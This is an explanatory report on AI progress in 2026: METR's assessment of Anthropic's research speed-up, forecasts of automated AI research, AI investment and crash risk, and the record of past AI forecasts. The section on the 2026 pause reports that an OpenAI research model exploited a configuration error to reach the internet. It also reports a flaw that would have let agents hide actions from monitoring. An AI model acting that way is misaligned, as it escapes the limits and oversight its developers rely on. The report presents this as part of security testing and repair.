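If horizons on these tasks had doubled about every four months at both 50% and 80% success, the gap between them and benchmark horizons would be constant, and Naam's factor of 33 would mean a delay of less than two years. If they had doubled every eight months, they would have grown less than fourfold over the 15 months, while benchmark horizons grew more than 13-fold. The gap would then have more than tripled. The choice of tasks or the human times could hardly explain that increase, because both would have been the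 same for every model.

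## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The gap between benchmarks and real work matters most in AI research, because a model useful there could help its makers build the next one sooner. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR's staff access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In an assessment published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI had caused most of the speed-up.

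One doubling of the pace is not yet an intelligence explosion, which would require progress to keep accelerating.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens, but METR says it took no payment.

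The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is "around twice", but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could still see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend.

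This may be why Epoch AI's public index has shown no similar acceleration since GPT-5. That index also tracks the best model from any company, so Anthropic could speed up without changing the trend much.

METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power, reasoning that also appears in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment's opening pages. For progress to accelerate that much, some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

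### Doubts about the doubling

METR's estimate of the acceleration depends on how it analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternative analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent change look too large. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores could be the better guide.

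AECI also measures well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned that progress on messier tasks may not have accelerated as much. OpenAI's figures are a reason to take this warning seriously, because they show that the 80% time horizon on its own research tasks has grown slowly. But METR also noted that AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

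Outsiders cannot weigh these possibilities properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

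Anthropic's private estimates were close to METR's. The company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR and Anthropic were using much of the same data, so their agreement is only limited confirmation.

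Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed their early warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. The index alone cannot show whether Anthropic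 has reached a factor of two, because its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

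METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. Developers can also be wrong about the direction of the effect, as they were in METR's 2025 trial.

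A 12-fold gain is also a stronger claim than it may seem. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explained that even a fourfold gain, taken literally, means a company would do equally well without AI if every technical employee could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into each hour. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful at the time.

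Code output is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic found that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a July post in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher can achieve.

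Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, although its own models made the ratings. If those tasks used to take 26% of all research time, and Claude now did them instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, research would be 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Most of a doubling would therefore have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead. Staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

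METR's estimate applies only to Anthropic, and Google has reported no significant acceleration of its own AI research. OpenAI's success rates on research tasks don't measure how much sooner the next model arrives. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased research labour by more than a factor of two, because researchers are only one of several inputs. Cotra works through the steps. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. METR found no acceleration in training compute. If algorithms used to provide half the growth, they now have to grow three times as fast to double the total:

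$$\tfrac{1}{2}+3\times\tfrac{1}{2}=2$$

If they used to provide two thirds, a factor of 2.5 is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. If the supply of this compute hasn't accelerated, making algorithmic progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times as much because the easiest improvements are gone after months of fast progress, and the rest take more work.

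Cotra's tenfold result is close to the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls, but the similarity is weak support for either number. Her calculation starts from METR's doubling, so it cannot confirm that doubling, and she calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. The figure also depends on compute for experiments growing no faster than before.

### Extra computing power for experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges that last assumption. When AI lets researchers write and test more ideas, he argues, the company has a strong reason to give them more compute to run the tests. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but research compute, which runs the experiments, is a separate quantity. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

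$$\text{software progress}\;\propto\;L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

Here L is research labour, from people and AI together, and C is research compute. The value of extra compute is proportional to (L/C) raised to the power 0.55. If AI triples L, extra compute becomes 1.8 times as valuable, and it returns to its old value only when C triples too. If the price of compute stays constant, a company that spends its money well should therefore increase research compute by the same factor as AI increases labour.

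If software progress became 1.7 times as fast because of labour alone, labour must have risen 2.6-fold, since 2.6 to the power 0.55 is about 1.7. If research compute rose by the same factor as labour, each needed to rise only 1.7-fold. Labour would then multiply the pace of progress by 1.34, and compute would multiply it by a further 1.27, giving 1.7 in total. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the increase and compute 45%.

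Applied to METR's guess, this split reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%. Research compute accounts for another 36%, and other causes still account for the remaining 20%. The formula covers only software, so labour would have to grow more for progress as a whole to be 1.7 times as fast. If software normally provides half of all progress, software progress would have to be 2.4 times as fast. That requires 4.9 times as much labour, or 2.4 times as much of both labour and compute, but the 55:45 split stays the same.

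The objection also weakens the case for a tenfold gain in labour. With Cotra's equal weights, making algorithmic progress two to three times faster takes only two to three times as much labour if research compute grows by the same factor. This doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

But Anthropic may not have been able to increase research compute that quickly. It has to buy the chips or take them from training and serving customers, and both get harder the more it does them. If labour rose tenfold and research compute only doubled, labour would contribute 80% of their combined effect instead of 55%, and AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 64%. METR may also have counted extra research compute among the other causes already, in which case its figure of 80% for AI's share would stand. Outsiders can't check this because of the redactions.

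Part of the disagreement is about which gains count as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought extra compute only because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, then AI also indirectly caused the gain from that compute. The distinction between AI's direct effect and the effect of extra compute still matters for forecasts, because the supply of chips can limit an acceleration that needs ever more of them. Tadepalli thinks it also strengthens the case for regulations that restrict research compute.

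Knowing how fast Anthropic's research compute has grown would resolve much of the dispute. McCandlish said on 5 November that the company planned to publish an analysis of its speed of progress in the coming weeks, including how it stands against its policy. But he had just argued against revealing the causes of the speed-up, and research compute is likely one of them.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

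Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, separates two conclusions that people have drawn from METR's assessment. One is that AI will soon automate AI research. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the evidence strong for the first and moderate for the second. He breaks the feedback loop into three stages:

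1. A more capable model does more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on compute.
3. More research effort produces a more capable model.

Davidson changed his mind most about how much labour a better model provides. Anthropic's scores rose by about two years' worth of earlier progress, and he had expected that to add much less labour than METR's assessment implies.

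Davidson learned less about whether extra labour can make up for scarce compute. If the pace of progress has doubled while training compute grew at its usual rate, extra labour must have helped, which counts against the most extreme views of compute as a bottleneck. The first version of his post, published six days earlier, said the doubling ruled those views out. The revised wording is safer, because research compute could have grown faster even if training compute did not. Davidson finds a milder bottleneck more plausible, in which compute limits progress only once progress is several times as fast as today, and METR's data cannot test that. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers could not find them without more training compute.

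Davidson thinks research effort also produces somewhat more progress than he had assumed, because part of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from improvements being easier to find. If AI did not supply much of the extra labour, this estimate should be higher still to explain the faster progress, unless hiring or research compute also sped up a lot, which is Tadepalli's explanation.

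Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of how strong the loop must be to accelerate progress. Suppose each doubling of capability also doubles research labour, while research compute stays fixed. Research effort then rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the next doubling of capability takes 1.3 times as much effort as the last, it arrives 11% sooner, and progress accelerates. If it takes 1.6 times as much, it arrives about 10% later, and progress slows even though AI is doing more of the research. If labour instead quadruples with each doubling of capability, research effort rises 2.14-fold, and progress can accelerate even if each doubling is much harder than the last.

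METR's data do not show these numbers. A company that adopts good coding agents could speed up once and then hold that pace, but for a year its scores would look much like the start of an explosion. METR saw a significant risk of further acceleration because it had observed no strong diminishing returns, but warned that it might be missing important bottlenecks. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson thinks either outcome is still possible. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress much faster, and in his first version he put the gain at two to three times.

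### A forecast of automated research in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts five days after METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues focus on the arrival of the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than anyone else in the group, gave even odds that this would happen before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027.

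They took METR's figures to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about what 80% of a 90% speed-up gives. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
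| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. Most of the simple extrapolations leave out further acceleration from automation, so they could be too slow. The one based on staff reports could also be too fast, because staff may exaggerate.

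The earliest date comes from the group's own model, which simulates many possible futures. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Before METR's assessment, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large, so the forecast comes from a small and unusual set of runs. Such an unlikely result can also mean that the model is wrong, in which case the remaining runs are a poor guide to what happens next. The group looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the estimated arrival later, because it implied slower growth.

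The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as the biggest influence on their forecasts, and two of the other methods use Anthropic's staff reports or automation ratings. A different reading of METR's data would change the starting point considerably. If the acceleration is 1.4, as METR found with all developers included, and AI causes 80% of it, the speed-up from AI is 1.3. If the acceleration is 1.9 but Tadepalli is right about AI's share, the speed-up is 1.4. Neither figure would be so surprising, since Greenblatt had expected a speed-up between 1.15 and 1.3 this year.

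A smaller effect from AI would not by itself rule out a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast, extending that trend gives an early date whatever the cause. The cause matters more for what follows, because progress driven by AI's own contribution could keep accelerating, while progress driven by extra chips would need a growing supply of them. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their forecast for the superhuman researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much, and they urge the industry to pause.

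## Whether a financial crash or a deliberate pause would stop progress

Forecasts of automated AI research in 2027 assume that companies can keep buying computing power and that nobody stops them from using it. Even if the methods still worked, investors could stop paying for new data centres, or companies and governments could decide to slow down.

### Eden's forecast and Grunewald's reply

In early 2023 William Eden gave three reasons to expect an AI winter. He thought AI systems were too unreliable and too hard to understand for the most valuable work, where being right 99% of the time is not enough. He doubted they would get much better, because chips were no longer getting cheaper quickly and the world's compute would probably grow to no more than about 100 times what it was. He also expected low profits, since analysts estimated that a ChatGPT answer cost three to five times as much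 as a Google search.

Grunewald replied that the probability of a winter by 2030 was only 5%, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global AI investment. He argued that AI seems unreliable because people focus mostly on its newest abilities, while performance on any given task usually improves fast. He added that companies could spend more on chips if chips improved more slowly, and that cheaper hardware would close AI's cost gap with search in three to six years. He thought a winter would most likely happen because scaling stopped working, models never became able to handle unfamiliar problems, or good data ran out.

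Investment has risen steeply since then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending (on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets) at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, about three times the 2024 total. These figures include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out every other investor, so they are only a rough guide to Grunewald's measure. If the four companies halved their spending from the 2026 level, that would meet his definition of a winter, but they would still be spending nearly 50% more than in 2024.

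Eden's worry about profits has held up better. Grunewald noted that OpenAI reportedly expected $1 billion of revenue in 2024. According to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI took in ten times that in a single quarter of 2026, but it still lost more than it earned.

One of Grunewald's arguments may no longer apply. He thought investors were paying for ordinary products, so they would not leave just because transformative AI was late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves itself and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anyone who buys the shares on that basis could be disappointed by slow progress even if the products sell well.

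### Who pays for AI now

The AI boom of the 1980s relied heavily on government programmes and on a market for Lisp machines worth about half a billion dollars. Most of the money for AI now comes from a few very profitable companies. The table combines Fitzgerald's spending forecasts with the nine-month totals in *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) and the free cash flow figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending.

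| Company | Capital spending, January–September 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $175.7 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $132 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $106 billion | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $83.1 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Over those nine months the four companies generated $498 billion from their operations and invested $496.7 billion. A year earlier they generated $401.7 billion and invested $257.4 billion. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent over $66 billion in the same months of 2025.

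Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are also raising outside money. They issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Meta plans to issue another $95 billion of securities with the backing of three chipmakers.

AI developers depend on customers and investors. Anthropic's figures below are more reliable than OpenAI's because only Anthropic had to disclose its finances before selling shares.

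| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of November)* |
| Third-quarter revenue | about $17 billion | $10 billion* |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion* |
| Spending commitments | $901 billion, some extending to 2045 | about $750 billion by 2030 |

\* From unnamed sources.

Annualised revenue, or the run rate, projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's rose by $10 billion in October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Reports about OpenAI conflict. In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. A Wall Street Journal article reprinted as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) gives $50 billion for the end of November. That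 was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's forecast. The lower figure fits better with quarterly revenue of $10 billion, or $40 billion a year.

Anthropic's losses can also be misleading. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) attributes about $94 billion of that to an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did.

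### Why investors might be overpaying

EconoFact distinguishes two kinds of bubble, which often occur together, and AI could have both. In a financial bubble, people buy shares because they expect the price to keep rising. In a real-economy bubble, companies build far more than anyone needs yet.

Investors are counting on enormous growth. In November Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) valued the company the next day at about $1.6 trillion, or 40 times its sales over the past year. Companies in the S&P 500 trade at about 20 times their profits. If Anthropic eventually kept a quarter of its revenue as profit and traded at the same multiple, it would be worth five times its sales. To justify the $1.6 trillion valuation, its yearly sales would therefore have to rise eightfold to about $320 billion,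 which is four times its October run rate. By early December the shares had risen to 45% above $83, a price that would require even more growth.

Suppliers are also financing their customers. NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026) reports a warning from the broker JM Financial that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases. Nvidia, Google, Broadcom and other partners also agreed to invest $26 billion in Anthropic. When an AI company spends such money on its investors' chips and cloud services, the suppliers report higher sales, their shares rise and they can invest more. If outside investors withdraw, the process reverses, and the suppliers lose both a customer and the value of their stake. JM Financial compares this with the telecom bust of 1999–2001 and considers OpenAI's smaller, cheaper funding round in November an early sign of trouble.

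Even useful AI might earn its developers little. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run the model without paying the developer. If these models become nearly as good as the leading ones, companies such as OpenAI will have to lower their prices. OpenAI has already cut prices sharply, although competition with Anthropic may also explain the cuts. EconoFact calls it a profitability bust when AI benefits its users but not its developers.

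A crash would have wide effects because a few technology companies make up a large share of the stock market. Prices have already fallen a long way since early October, and by 1 December an index of US chipmakers was down 45% from its peak and Oracle was down 70%, according to *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026). The column also describes a study by researchers at Cambridge University and London Business School, who used language models to analyse 170 years of *Economist* articles. They put the probability that US shares were in a bubble at the end of September as high as 97%. They also found that the articles had exaggerated the danger of a crash, implying on average a 20% chance of a major collapse within six months, when the true frequency was 5.7%.

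### The reply from revenue

Because earnings are still strong, JM Financial thinks investors are reacting to higher interest rates, political resistance to data centres and weak financing. Nvidia's revenue, for example, doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. But this is poor evidence against a bubble, because that revenue comes largely from the spending that might prove excessive, and it would look strong even just before a crash.

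Sales to the people and firms that use AI are better evidence. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times as high as a year earlier, and about 250 customers each pay it at least $10 million a year. It has committed to spend $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. Its revenue would have to grow by only about a third to cover this spending, although it has other costs.

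OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its $750 billion of commitments come to nearly $190 billion a year until 2030, almost four times its current run rate. Its revenue reportedly stopped growing after September because users were unimpressed by GPT-6.2. Anthropic's quarterly growth has also slowed, from over 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which is still extremely fast. These results suggest that demand is real and that customers can switch developers quickly.

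### How much a crash would cut spending

A loss of outside funding would affect OpenAI much more than Anthropic. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was −109%, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it spent $2.09 for every dollar it earned and would have to cut its costs by 52% to break even. Anthropic's margin was −3%, so it would have to cut its costs by only about 3%. Neither would have to make these cuts immediately, because OpenAI ended September with over $130 billion on its balance sheet and Anthropic had about as much even before it sold shares.

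The large technology companies could probably avoid cutting their investment. JM Financial puts the capital spending of the four largest US cloud companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, at $935 billion in 2027. If the cash they generate grows by another 24%, they will have about $820 billion, which is more than they are spending in 2026. They could therefore keep increasing their investment a little without borrowing. They would halve it only if they decided that new data centres were a bad investment or lost much of their other income.

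### What slower spending would do to capabilities

A crash would not make existing models worse, since a trained model is a file that companies can keep using. It would affect how quickly better ones arrived. Training compute for leading models has grown about fourfold a year. Grunewald used an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. Higher spending must account for most of the rest:

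$$\underbrace{4}_{\text{compute}}\;\approx\;\underbrace{2.9}_{\text{spending}}\times\underbrace{1.4}_{\text{compute per dollar}}$$

Better algorithms add the equivalent of another threefold increase in compute each year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for about 42% of the growth in effective compute, cheaper hardware for 13% and algorithms for 45%.

If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow at 58% of its earlier rate. A time horizon that had doubled every four months would double about every seven months. If algorithmic progress also slowed in proportion to the growth of compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the doubling time would be about 17 months. A slowdown that large would count as a stall if it lasted, though AI researchers might make it less severe.

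The full effect would take some years, because companies keep the chips they have already bought. Suppose a company spends $100 billion, $200 billion and $400 billion in three successive years. The table shows how fast its total compute grows afterwards, assuming no chips wear out.

| Spending after the third year | Next year | Year after | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | 187% | 181% | 179% |
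| Stays at $400 billion | 93% | 67% | 56% |
| Halves to $200 billion and stays there | 47% | 44% | 43% |

Whether the company holds spending flat or halves it, its compute growth slowly approaches 39% a year, the rate at which hardware improves. Halving the budget eventually leaves the company with half the compute it would have had with flat spending, which puts it about two years behind. The lasting slowdown happens because spending stops growing, which it would do even without a crash once the company reached the limit of what it could afford.

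Hardware might also improve more slowly. Chipmakers hardly depended on AI during the earlier downturns, but AI companies are now among the main buyers of the most advanced chips. Without their business, chipmakers would have less money to develop better chips.

### What earlier busts left behind

American railway companies borrowed heavily in the 19th century to build lines. According to EconoFact, they eventually offered more bonds than investors wanted, many of them went bankrupt and one of New York's biggest banks failed, which led to the panic of 1873. The tracks remained, and new owners could run trains on them without earning back the original cost. After the dot-com crash of 2000, many internet companies disappeared, but internet use kept growing. Google and Facebook later made the profits that earlier companies had lacked by selling advertising.

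An AI crash would leave behind trained models, published research, skilled people and data centres with their power connections. The chips would lose their value much sooner than railway tracks did. If compute per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the same money will buy about seven times as much compute after six years. Cheap second-hand chips could support research for a few years, but over decades they could not replace continued investment. EconoFact also gives the example of canals, which railways made redundant. Similarly, if a different kind of AI overtook language models, some of what survived the crash might have little use.

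### The 2026 pause and calls for a slowdown

A company can also stop training by choice. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. METR and Redwood Research later reported that an earlier review had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

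The pause lasted less than a month. If time horizons double every four months, a one-month delay makes a model's horizon 16% shorter, a difference far too small to see in METR's data. The same delay lowers a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about one point. The actual effect was probably smaller, since a company can still buy chips and plan experiments while training is paused. Other developers could also continue, so a pause at one company might not delay the world's best model.

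Amodei wants a longer and broader slowdown. In September he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, though he added that "progress will still seem fast". Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Anthropic released two new versions of Claude on 9 November. Slowing down alone would also be expensive for the company, because $70.7 billion of its commitments, equal to 87% of its October run rate, fall due in the year to September 2027. If it fell behind, it could lose the customers whose revenue it needs to meet those commitments.

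Local voters can slow AI without any agreement among developers. In the November midterm elections, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres favoured restrictions, according to JM Financial. *Investors wipe US$2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (Lee, 2026) links the fall in technology shares to the Democrats' gains in those elections. Companies can often build elsewhere, so the votes are more likely to cause delays and higher costs than to stop construction. Delays could still matter because electric power is the tightest physical limit on training.

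Companies can recover from a pause more easily than from a crash. When OpenAI paused, it still had its staff, chips and money, so it could resume within weeks. The field took about two decades to recover from the crash of the late 1980s. A binding limit on all leading developers could hold back progress for as long as it lasted. If the limit covered only training, hardware and algorithms would keep improving, and developers could recover much of the lost progress once it ended.

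## How AI forecasts have turned out

Many AI forecasts can now be checked, though not yet the forecast that AI will automate AI research in 2027. People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed, as have the deadlines for hundreds of narrower forecasts. Expert panels have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while well-known optimists have often expected AI to change ordinary life sooner than it did.

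### Predictions of human-level AI since 1950

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI roughly as capable as a person. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50% chance, or the median of several experts' estimates. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or a superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged.

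Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. This fits the old complaint that AI is always 20 years away, which is near enough to seem important but too distant for the forecaster to be proved wrong any time soon. The data did not support another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just before they die. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be tested for this fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

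The paper's best-known conclusion, that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, rests on a mistake. The paper reported that 34% of experts and 39% of non-experts chose a date 16 to 25 years away. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the database does not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column showing whether a prediction relied on unexplained expert judgement, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and four others counted as both experts and non-experts. Both authors accept the correction.

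Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by each person's field:

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People working on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. The groups are small, but the difference is clear. The AGI researchers may have known more about the subject, or optimists may have been more likely to choose it.

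Armstrong and Sotala's general argument for distrusting such dates doesn't depend on the mistake. Experts judge best when they handle many similar cases and soon learn whether they were right. Someone predicting the first human-level AI gets no such feedback.

### How many early researchers were optimists

Writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, Muehlhauser (2016) traced the most famous early predictions about AI to their original sources. He concluded that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real but that later accounts often exaggerate it. Herbert Simon, for example, expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs even after machines could technically do them. Marvin Minsky denied telling *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The article contained other errors, including the wrong first name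 for Alan Turing.

Most early AI publications gave no date for human-level AI, and pessimists may have had less reason to write about the subject. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI is a better guide to typical opinion in the field. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks this group "did pretty well" because its most common answer was more than 50 years. The 50 years ended in 2022, so that answer was correct, but nearly three in five respondents had expected AI sooner. The survey therefore supports a milder version of the usual story, in which most of the field was too optimistic but few people expected success within a decade or two.

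The boom of the 1980s is weaker evidence about AGI forecasts because investors in expert systems were mostly wrong about the market for a narrow product. The collection of predictions that Muehlhauser studied also includes only three dates for human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February 2023, just before GPT-4 appeared, using the Brier score:

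$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The researchers scored 0.21, where lower is better. Levermore judged that AI had managed 10 of the tasks, and the researchers had expected about nine by then. Their score would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. So their timing was about right overall, but only because their errors cancelled out. AI learned to write simple Python programs before their median date of 2026, while robots still could not fold laundry as well as people, though the researchers had expected them to by early 2022.

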